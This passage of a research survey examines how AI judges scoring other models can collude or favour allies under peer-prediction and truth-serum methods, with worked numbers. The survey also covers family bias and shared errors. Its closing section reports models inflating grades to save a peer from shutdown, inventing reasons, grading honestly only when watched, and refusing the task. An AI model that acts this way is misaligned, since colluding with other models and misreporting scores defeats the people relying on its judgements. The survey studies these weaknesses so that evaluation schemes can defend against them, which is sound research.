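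According to Han and colleagues, under several multi-task methods honest judges score at least as high as they would in any other equilibrium, and under some they score at least as high as they would with any joint strategy. They know of no single-item method with the same property. Even in theory, the guarantee allows ties, and under Dasgupta and Ghosh's version judges can score just as high if they all reverse their reports. That should be easy to notice, because good work would get bad grades.

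A more serious problem is that these guarantees assume each judge sees only its own impression of an item's quality. Real judges see much more and can coordinate on anything they all notice. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that participants may agree on a signal that is easy to observe. For a coalition of judges, that signal could be who wrote the answer. Suppose an allied policy wrote half of the answers, and its answers are no better or worse than the rest. Judges that pass all of its answers and fail all the others always agree on the same item but agree only half the time on different items. They earn 0.5 points from each other, nearly three times what honest judges earn. They earn nothing from honest judges, so with the numbers above, the coalition would need 37 of 100 judges to profit.

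### What people do in experiments

The theory predicts that participants could coordinate on dishonest reports, but it doesn't predict that they will. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting information that nobody can verify and found little evidence about how well they work. In the clearest test of peer prediction, Gao and others (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game over many rounds. Each worker received one of two signals and could report either one, and the researchers showed the workers what every combination of reports would pay.

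The workers quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better than honest ones. A control group that received a fixed payment was more honest. Lehmann points out that the experiment made coordination easy, because the workers could see the payoffs and had many rounds to learn. Honesty also took no effort, since the workers only had to repeat a signal they were given. A fixed payment might do worse when participants have to work to form an opinion. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers did not tell the workers that honesty was an equilibrium.

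AI judges in training resemble these workers in some ways. They go through many more rounds and receive a reward for each report, even if nobody explains the game to them. But unlike the workers, they often have to work hard to form an honest opinion, and agreeing on a fixed report would save them that effort.

People seem to behave better when they are scored against a group outside the game. In a trial that Lehmann describes, Karger and others gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team with a strong record. Those people were more accurate than participants with no incentive for accuracy, and about as accurate as those whose forecasts were scored against the true results. But they had no way to coordinate with the team they were predicting, so the trial is weak evidence of what happens when judges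 score one another.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Their method uses *participants*, the policies that answer a question, and *experts*, which are usually much smaller models. An expert only estimates how likely a given text is, which any language model can do, and never rates whether an answer is good.

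The algorithm goes through every combination of a source, a target and an expert, where the source and target are both participants. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once without help and once after reading the source's answer. The two scores are then:

- source's score: log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer);
- expert's score: log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) + log P(target's answer).

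If the source's answer makes the expert consider the target's answer ten times as likely, the source earns ln 10, or about 2.3 points. An informed answer should help the expert predict even the mistakes of weaker participants, while an uninformed one does little to help it predict a stronger participant. The expert does best by giving its real estimates because its own score applies the logarithmic rule to both of its forecasts.

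Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. The subtraction in the source's score rules out "everyone says pass". If all participants always give the same answer, and the expert knows this, the expert can predict the answer without the source's help, so the source scores zero. When the models start from different beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all from the same population. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that neither result covers collusion.

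The guarantee also depends on the expert knowing what the participants are doing. Suppose several participants agree to write the same unusual text. An expert that doesn't expect the text will give it a tiny probability at first and a very high one after seeing a copy, so each colluder earns a large reward. An expert trained on its own score would learn to expect the text, but Qiu and colleagues didn't train their experts this way. They also didn't calculate rewards for the experts in their experiments, because they considered weak models unlikely to deceive. The experiments therefore don't show whether the expert's score would stop an expert from favouring an allied participant.

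### Training a large model with a small expert

In the main training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. One of the four had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about 60 times fewer parameters. Qiu and colleagues first damaged the Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, making the answer with the higher peer prediction score more likely and the other less likely.

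This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than forming the pairs from a judge's direct ratings, even when the judge was a 7B model. The correct answers were used only to measure the outcome. However, the pairs were fixed in advance, so the policy could not try new answers and learn what the expert would reward. It is unclear how well the method would work over a long period of reinforcement learning.

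Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. They instructed copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and varied the expert's size from 0.135B to 7B parameters. Deceptive answers were generally easier to detect when the expert was weaker relative to the participants. A direct judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

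Their explanation compares the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness makes little difference to its prediction. A weak juror depends more on the witness, so honest testimony helps it more and false testimony does more damage. The pattern also held with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

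How reliably an expert favors honest answers depends on more than its size. When Qiu and colleagues compared one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of six experts, a 7B model, scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions. A 3B expert grading two copies of a 7B model scored the honest one higher only 44% of the time, worse than chance. A developer would have to test each combination of models on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

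They also combined several experts into one weighted score. Adding experts helped most when each one's weight was inversely proportional to its size, so that a 0.135B expert had about 52 times the weight of a 7B one. A developer would normally give the larger models in a panel of judges more weight.

Detecting deception is easier than recognising a correct answer. In a separate test with four participants of different sizes, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert but −0.16 with a 7B expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. A 7B judge that rated the answers directly reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong measure tend to be low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics,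 close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### When half the participants deceive

To study collusion, Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the same questions and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7B expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones, so using the scores as a reward would have trained the models to deceive.

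A 360M expert did much better. Honest participants scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed across subjects when three were. Qiu and colleagues also checked how a participant's score would have changed if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others kept their answers. With the small expert, participants scored higher overall by being honest in every case, even against three deceptive participants.

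This is encouraging, but the deceptive participants were not really colluding, because each followed an instruction to deceive without agreeing on a false answer or trying to raise its score. If participants coordinated their answers, each answer would be easier to predict from the others, and the participants would probably score better. The test also didn't cover coalitions that include the expert.

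*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies peer scoring to the judges instead. Several judges, which the paper calls discriminators, independently evaluate the answers of a policy, which it calls the generator. Each judge's reward depends on how its reports compare with the others', without reference to correct answers. The policy is rewarded for answers that match the majority view among the more confident judges. If most of those judges settled on the same mistaken standard, the policy would learn to meet it, and no verified result would reveal the mistake.

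## Scoring judges on surprising agreement: Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the developer to know how often judges agree with one another. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, found a way to get that information from the judges. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each judge to give a verdict and to forecast what share of the judges will give each verdict. It rewards verdicts that are more common than the judges forecast.

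### The two parts of the score

The verdict part of a judge's score is

ln(actual share of its verdict / geometric mean of all the judges' forecasts for that verdict).

The geometric mean of ten forecasts is the tenth root of their product. If 60% of the panel says "pass" and the geometric mean of the forecasts is 50%, each judge who says "pass" earns ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18.

The forecast part rewards accuracy. If a share f of the panel says "pass" and the judge forecast y, it earns

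f ln(y/f) + (1 − f) ln((1 − y)/(1 − f)).

The forecast part of the score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. A developer can choose how much this part counts. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that when the two parts count equally, the panel's scores add up to zero whatever the judges report. This suits judge weights because their total is fixed.

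### Why an honest judge expects to beat the forecasts

People tend to overestimate how common their own view is, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Some of this is reasonable, because a person's own view is evidence about what others think. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example that we can apply to judges. Suppose 70% of programs are good, and judges form the impression "pass" for 80% of good programs and 10% of bad ones. A judge with a "pass" impression expects 76% of the other judges to share it, while a judge with a "fail" impression expects 34% of the others to say "pass".

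The panel's average forecast combines forecasts from both groups. In a very large panel, a judge with a "pass" impression therefore expects "pass" to get 76% of the verdicts but a geometric mean forecast of 63%. It expects to score 0.19 on the verdict part by saying "pass" and −0.24 by saying "fail". The same reasoning applies to a judge in the minority, which expects few judges to share its verdict, but more than the rest of the panel predicts.

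This argument assumes a common prior, meaning that all judges start with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusion from the same impression. The developer doesn't need to know those beliefs. Prelec's original proof also assumes an unlimited number of respondents. A large enough finite panel also works, but the size needed depends on the judges' beliefs, which the developer doesn't know. Honesty is only one of several equilibria. For example, if every judge says "pass" and forecasts that 100% of judges will say "pass", they all score zero.

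Evidence from people is mostly indirect. According to Lehmann, most studies told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Their reports became more accurate, but these studies tested the effect of the promise rather than the scoring method. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants heard no such promise and only saw their scores as they went along. They gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names, but they had no partners to collude with.

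### A version for small panels

The original method can fail badly with few judges. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that, with the beliefs above, a judge in a panel of three that has a "pass" impression expects a total score of −0.45 if it is honest and 0.30 if it says "fail". For small groups, the formula estimates the share of "pass" verdicts from a single other judge and smooths it to at most two thirds. An honest "pass" judge expects a forecast of 76% in that case, so "pass" looks less common than forecast.

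Their robust version works for any panel of three or more, but only with two possible verdicts. For each judge, the developer picks two others, a reference and a peer:

- The developer takes the reference's forecast for "pass" and moves it up if the judge said "pass" or down if it said "fail". The size of the move is the forecast's distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, so 34% becomes 68% or 0%.
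- A quadratic scoring rule then scores this adjusted forecast against the peer's verdict. It scores the judge's own forecast against the same verdict.

A judge in effect chooses between two forecasts when it gives its verdict, and the quadratic rule gives it a higher expected score for the one closer to its belief. Witkowski and Parkes proved that this is always the forecast that matches its honest verdict, provided the other judges are honest. In the panel of three, a judge with a "pass" impression expects to score 0.79 on the verdict part if it is honest and 0.66 if it lies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

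### A small lie that helps allies

In Prelec's method, each judge's forecast helps set the standard used to score the other judges' verdicts. Allied judges that say "pass" can therefore help one another by forecasting fewer "pass" verdicts than they expect.

In a hypothetical example, six of ten judges say "pass" and all ten forecast 60%, so everyone scores zero. Three of the "pass" judges then agree to lower, or shade, their forecasts to 50%. The geometric mean of the ten forecasts falls to about 57%, so each of the three gains 0.055 on the verdict part of the score. Each also loses 0.020 for the less accurate forecast, for a net gain of 0.035.

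| Allies' forecast | Gain on the verdict part | Loss on the forecast part | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.020 | +0.035 |
| 43% | 0.100 | 0.058 | +0.042 |
| 30% | 0.208 | 0.192 | +0.016 |
| 5% | 0.745 | 1.145 | −0.400 |

Small lies benefit the coalition because the scoring curve is flat at its peak, which is the honest forecast. The loss from deviating from it grows with the square of the distance, while the help to allies grows roughly in proportion to the distance. When the allies shade their forecasts by one percentage point, each loses 0.0002 and gains 0.005. The best forecast for this coalition is 43%, the share of "pass" verdicts among the seven judges outside it.

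As a result, the four "fail" judges lose 0.067 each. The three honest "pass" judges gain 0.055 each without doing anything, so influence moves from the policy's critics to its supporters. If judges have a minimum weight, a judge already at that minimum can tell larger lies without losing any more weight. If one such judge forecasts 5%, every "pass" judge gains 0.25.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a very large group cannot raise its average verdict score by agreeing in advance on how to answer. But the proof covers only groups in which every member follows the same rule and submits its best forecast, and the three allies do neither.

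### Which versions prevent it

A developer could make the forecast part of the score count ten times as much, which would cut the coalition's best net gain from 0.042 to 0.003. But the scores would then no longer add up to zero, and judges would gain weight mainly for predicting other judges.

Leaving allies' forecasts out of the score works better, if the developer knows who the allies are. Prelec's formula for small groups compares judges in pairs and leaves out only the two forecasts from each pair, so in the example an ally's score would still depend on the other allies' forecasts. Shading to 50% would still earn it 0.041 on the verdict part instead of 0.055. To block shading completely, the developer has to score each judge without any of its allies' forecasts. Grouping judges by company or model family would identify the obvious coalitions.

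This doesn't stop allies from coordinating their verdicts. Mytsyk and colleagues note that a bloc's shared answer looks surprisingly common if the forecasts describe an honest group. If three of the four "fail" judges switch to "pass" while the forecasts that count stay at 60%, the share of "pass" verdicts rises to 90% and each of the three judges earns 0.41 for its verdict.

The robust version limits shading because each forecast affects the verdict score of only one other judge. Two allies can still exploit it if one is the other's reference. Suppose the reference forecasts 40%, which the scoring rule adjusts to 80% when the judge's verdict is "pass", and the judge estimates a 50% chance that its peer's verdict will be "pass". If the reference shades its forecast to 35%, the adjusted forecast falls to 70%, closer to the judge's estimate. The judge's expected score rises by 0.05, while the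 reference's falls by only 0.0025. Drawing each judge's reference from a different model family prevents this between known allies.

The peer must also come from outside the coalition. If every judge reports "pass" and forecasts 100%, each earns the maximum score of 2, whereas a judge that honestly reports "pass" in the panel of three has an expected score of about 1.61. Witkowski and Parkes also describe a randomised extension for four or more judges, which leaves out one judge at random and gives it the remainder of a fixed total. No equilibrium can then give the panel a higher total than honesty does, but a coalition within the panel could still gain while the outsiders lose.

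A developer can also calculate the forecasts instead of asking for them, which leaves no forecast for a model to distort. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses past answers to estimate how often one model gives a particular answer, given another model's answer. Allies could still influence the estimates by disagreeing on items they don't care about, so that their later agreement looks more surprising.

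### Paying more for rare verdicts

The Peer Truth Serum (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) rewards a judge only if a peer gives the same verdict. The reward is inversely proportional to that verdict's past frequency, which comes from a public record rather than from forecasts.

In the program example from peer prediction, 65% of verdicts are "pass", so a judge that matches a peer on "pass" scores 1/0.65 = 1.54, and one that matches on "fail" scores 1/0.35 = 2.86. A judge with a "fail" impression expects 46% of its peers to share it, so its expected score is 1.33 for saying "fail" and only 0.82 for saying "pass". The method requires that forming an impression raises a judge's estimate of how common that impression is by a larger factor than its estimate for any other impression. Judges can differ in how much weight they give their own impressions, as long as this holds.

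Allies can exploit the higher reward for rare verdicts. If they always say "fail", the reward shrinks as the record adjusts. But they can instead agree on a cue unrelated to quality, such as a feature of the text, that makes them pass 65% of programs and fail the rest. The record then stays the same, and they earn an average of 2 from one another and 1 from honest judges, who earn about 1.18 from one another. With randomly chosen peers, three allies among ten judges are enough to profit, averaging 1.22 each.

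Faltings and colleagues assume that participants don't collude and that each takes part only once. Neither is a safe assumption for AI judges that grade thousands of items.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned the idea into a way of choosing an answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people forecast, even if most people chose another. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to say yes, while the other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg and expect 80% to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% say it, so the rule picks "no".

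The rule lets an informed minority win, but a dishonest minority can also exploit it. Suppose seven of ten judges say "fail" and forecast that 40% will say "pass". The other three, who are allies, say "pass" and forecast 0%. The average forecast for "pass" is 28%, below its actual share of 30%, so "pass" wins. Unless the developer also scores forecasts, the allies face no penalty for their false forecast.

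Language models are good at the forecasting this requires. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open-weight models (4 to 235 billion parameters) to answer yes-or-no questions and to predict what percentage of language models would say yes. The predictions closely tracked the actual votes, whereas a model's stated confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right. Accurate predictions make Prelec's second question practical, but they also help allies work out how far to shade.

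The surprisingly popular answer has been a poor guide to the truth. On 35 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the opposite answer did no better than chance. The rule works only when a minority knows the truth and knows that the others don't, and the models rarely included such a minority.

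Ai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by theory. Under their assumptions, the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. They attribute this to strong models having fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested four models as judges on 871 code review items. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32%. The method may therefore be more useful for estimating confidence than for choosing verdicts.

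### Copies of one model

The truth serum assumes that each judge's impression is separate evidence about the work. Copies of one model break this assumption if they see the same text and make the same mistakes. Liu blames shared training data for the method's poor accuracy. Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

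Copies can also gain weight without lying. Suppose a panel contains five copies that always agree and five independent judges, and each model says "pass" 60% of the time. The independent judges forecast a 60% pass rate. This is right on average even if they know about the copies, because they can't tell how the copies will vote.

Suppose the copies and three of the independent judges pass a program. The copies know that they will agree, so they correctly forecast that 80% of the judges will say "pass". The geometric mean of all ten forecasts is 69%, and each copy scores 0.14. The independent judges who said "pass" each score 0.05, and those who said "fail" each score −0.44. If the copies all say "fail" instead and forecast the result correctly, they each score 0.28. Their verdict is surprisingly common in both cases, so they gain weight just by being copies.

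### Truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues deliberately used a panel made up of one model. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, the small model SmolLM3-3B wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast. The truth serum scored the responses against one another, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. Training did not use the correct answers. The share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

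In this setting, the separate impressions are random samples of what the model believes. The method can therefore bring a model's answers closer to its beliefs, but it doesn't correct those beliefs. The method also barely changed three of four other small models on the same test. The fourth improved, but only after the researchers used correct answers to choose which stage of its training to keep.

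When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the forecast part of the reward, the model eventually gave the same answer to almost everything. Without a reward for accurate forecasts, a common answer can keep looking surprisingly common, much as it does when allies shade their forecasts. But rewarding only the forecast part reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full method did, and they could not explain why.

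The Peer Truth Serum worked about as well as Prelec's method, but neither the robust version nor its randomised extension significantly reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that a higher reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. They also note that the robust score is noisier because it depends on one reference and one peer instead of all 64 responses. If noise explains the robust version's result, a developer who chose it to keep allies apart would be training on a weaker signal.

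## Favouritism without agreement: shared style, shared errors and protected peers

Copies of one model can gain weight under the truth serum without coordinating, because they make the same mistakes. A judge can also favour a policy it has never communicated with. It may prefer text that resembles its own, overlook errors it would have made itself, or inflate the score of a model that would be shut down if it scored low. Rewarding honest reports doesn't correct the first two biases, because the judge is already reporting what it believes.

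### Judges that pick their own wrong answers

A judge may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because that answer is better. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) separated the two cases using reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Each model read a passage of about 4,200 words, chose one of four options and explained its choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own right answer, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

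Stronger judges showed more of the harmful kind of favouritism. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models in 73% of comparisons, but by the answer key it won only 66%. The two smallest of the five judges underrated themselves. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped more steeply on questions they had answered wrongly.

Part of that drop does not depend on the judge recognising its own work, because a judge that misread the passage when answering will probably misread it again when grading, and would then reject the right answer whoever wrote it. To measure how much style contributes, Mahbub and Feng had a different model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four judges chose their own wrong answer over a rival's right one.

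| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71% | 68% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% | 36% |

Replacing two words with synonyms reduced harmful self-preference by three to seven percentage points, although such a change should not affect a verdict. The replacements did not noticeably damage the answers. Human raters found no difference in quality between the two versions in 2,500 comparisons, and judges' verdicts changed much more when the words were replaced in their own answers than in other models' answers. Even after the replacements, three of the four judges chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

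Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. Harmful self-preference increased. They attribute this to what they call shared belief, meaning that with no difference in style left, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. The paraphrasing might also have weakened the rival's argument, since the judge disagreed with it.

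Another test put style and belief in conflict by pairing the judge's reasoning with the rival's option and the rival's reasoning with the judge's option. The three larger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. Style and belief therefore both contribute to favouritism, and rewording an answer affects only style.

Disguising authorship can also make a judge less likely to pick its own right answers. Across legitimate and harmful cases combined, replacing two words raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Results on programming tasks were also mixed. After another model restyled the code without changing what it did, Llama-3.3-70B correctly preferred GPT-4o's working program to its own faulty one in 50% of cases, up from 39%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figure stayed at 37%.

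Mahbub and Feng recommend that developers stop models from judging their own work. This removes the most obvious source of favouritism, but the replacement judge may be a model closely related to the policy.

### Bias towards relatives

Family bias is hard to measure because some families write better answers than others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers from the same four families. The judges made 9,312 judgements across 194 prompts, and none graded its own text. A family's support is the share of comparisons it wins, counting each tie as half a win.

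To measure favouritism, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, giving Qwen answers 62% support and the other families 46% on average, while the Yi judge looked neutral, giving about 50% to both.

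| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. All four judges favoured their own family, the Yi judge as much as the Qwen judge. The bias did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human ratings of the same answers, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

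Judge weights determine how much this matters. The Yi judge's bias raises the combined support for Yi answers by 1.9 points if all four judges have equal weight, and by 6.1 points if the Yi judge has 80% of the weight. For a rough sense of scale, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was about 1.1 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the bias. Judges predicted their own family's answers better, assigning each word fragment a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that familiarity may not be the cause, since something else could make a judge both predict an answer better and favour it.

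The true bias could also be larger than seven points. Judges contradicted themselves in 55% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted each of those pairs as a tie, which hides any family preference in them. The average bias was 21 points among the consistent verdicts, but some judges contributed a disproportionate share of those verdicts, so 21 points isn't a corrected estimate.

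Evidence from other models is more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their quality deserved. In a small check, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that a DeepSeek judge scored answers about 0.12 points higher than a Gemini judge did, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written them. The DeepSeek judge therefore showed no detectable family bias. Because judges differ, a developer has to measure each one's bias rather than assume a standard correction.

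A policy can also resemble a judge from another family. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and if the model that wrote the text later serves as the judge, it grades an imitation of its own writing. Researchers call this problem preference leakage. Awuni and colleagues studied a fixed set of models, so their figures don't measure this effect, but their finding about familiarity suggests how it could arise, since a policy trained on a judge's writing will tend to produce text that is predictable to the judge.

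*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also plant a hidden preference for one policy in a judge by tampering with a small part of its training data.

### Nine judges with two votes' worth of information

Using judges from several companies should dilute the bias of any one model family, but it helps much less if judges from different families make the same mistakes. Kohli measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

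Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every pair it got wrong. The correlation between two judges' lists is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same pairs and 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's. The average over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling then gives the effective number of votes among k judges whose errors have average correlation φ:

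k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. If the judges are equally accurate and all equally correlated, their average error varies from item to item as much as that of 2.18 independent judges would. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since five provide 1.95 effective votes and even an unlimited number would provide fewer than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between pairs explained only 7% of the shortfall. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

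Mixing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94. The effective number was 1.99 on picking the better of two answers, a task closer to ordinary judging.

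These results come from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and judges' errors on essays or long programs may be less alike. Some of the "errors" on the sentence pairs may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity isn't the main cause of the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Copies of one judge are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked each model for several verdicts on each item, with some randomness in its responses. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors from the same model ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 across models. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth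 1.04 independent votes.

### Why agreement-based weights reward a shared mistake

Weighting judges by how often they agree with the majority makes shared errors worse. Suppose a panel of five judges passes or fails a policy's programs. All five judge 80% of the programs correctly. The other 20% contain a type of bug that three of the judges overlook, so those three pass these programs while the other two correctly fail them. The three agree with the majority every time and the two better judges only 80% of the time, so the three get more weight.

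| How the developer sets weights | Combined weight of the three judges who overlook the bug |
|---|---|
| Equally | 60% |
| In proportion to agreement with the majority | 65% |
| In proportion to actual accuracy | 55% |

Weighting judges by agreement moves weight towards the less accurate ones. Basing the weights on actual accuracy also leaves those judges with more than half of the total, so the panel still passes every program with the bug.

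The policy can also reinforce the mistake. If training rewards the policy for passing, it may learn to write more programs with the overlooked bug. Once half of its programs contain the bug, the two better judges agree with the majority only half the time, and agreement-based weights give the other three judges 75% of the total weight. This meets both conditions for a self-reinforcing loop, although no model has communicated with another or tried to change a judge's weight.

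Kohli found that reweighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Using the correct answers to weight judges by accuracy raised the panel's score on the sentence task only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that infers each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, but raised accuracy on another task from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges helped on one task and hurt on another.

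### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

A judge might also change its verdict because of what will happen to the graded model. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, and varied only the instructions before each answer. A neutral version mentioned no consequences. The others told the judge that consistently low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

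The effect was largest on borderline answers, which contained subtly harmful material a lenient judge might excuse. The table shows how often each judge labelled these answers unsafe on two sets of safety prompts.

| Judge and prompt set | No consequences | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
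| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Every judge became more lenient on HarmBench, by as much as 9.8 points, but only DeepSeek-V3 did so under every condition on WildGuard. Across both sets and all answer types, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Leniency also prevented some errors. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled fewer harmless answers unsafe, 7.3% instead of 10%.

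Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, because approving a harmful model would then do more damage. They suggest that judges were more lenient instead because they avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But a judge trying to help the graded model would also be lenient if high scores led to deployment, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Warning judges about consequences that did not affect the graded model would have helped to separate them.

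Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning records for words related to the consequences and found none. They conclude that developers cannot detect this leniency by reading a judge's reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, because the search may not have worked properly. The search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful answers.

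### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at two University of California campuses, tested whether models would protect another model when this meant disobeying instructions. In one scenario, an AI agent graded another agent's answers against a benchmark, and the company would shut down any agent that scored below a threshold. The answers would fall below it if graded correctly. Company files described how well the two agents had worked together, but the grader had no instruction to protect its peer.

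All eight models in the study protected their peers in some scenarios. Some raised scores to keep a peer above the threshold. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching but inflated scores when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

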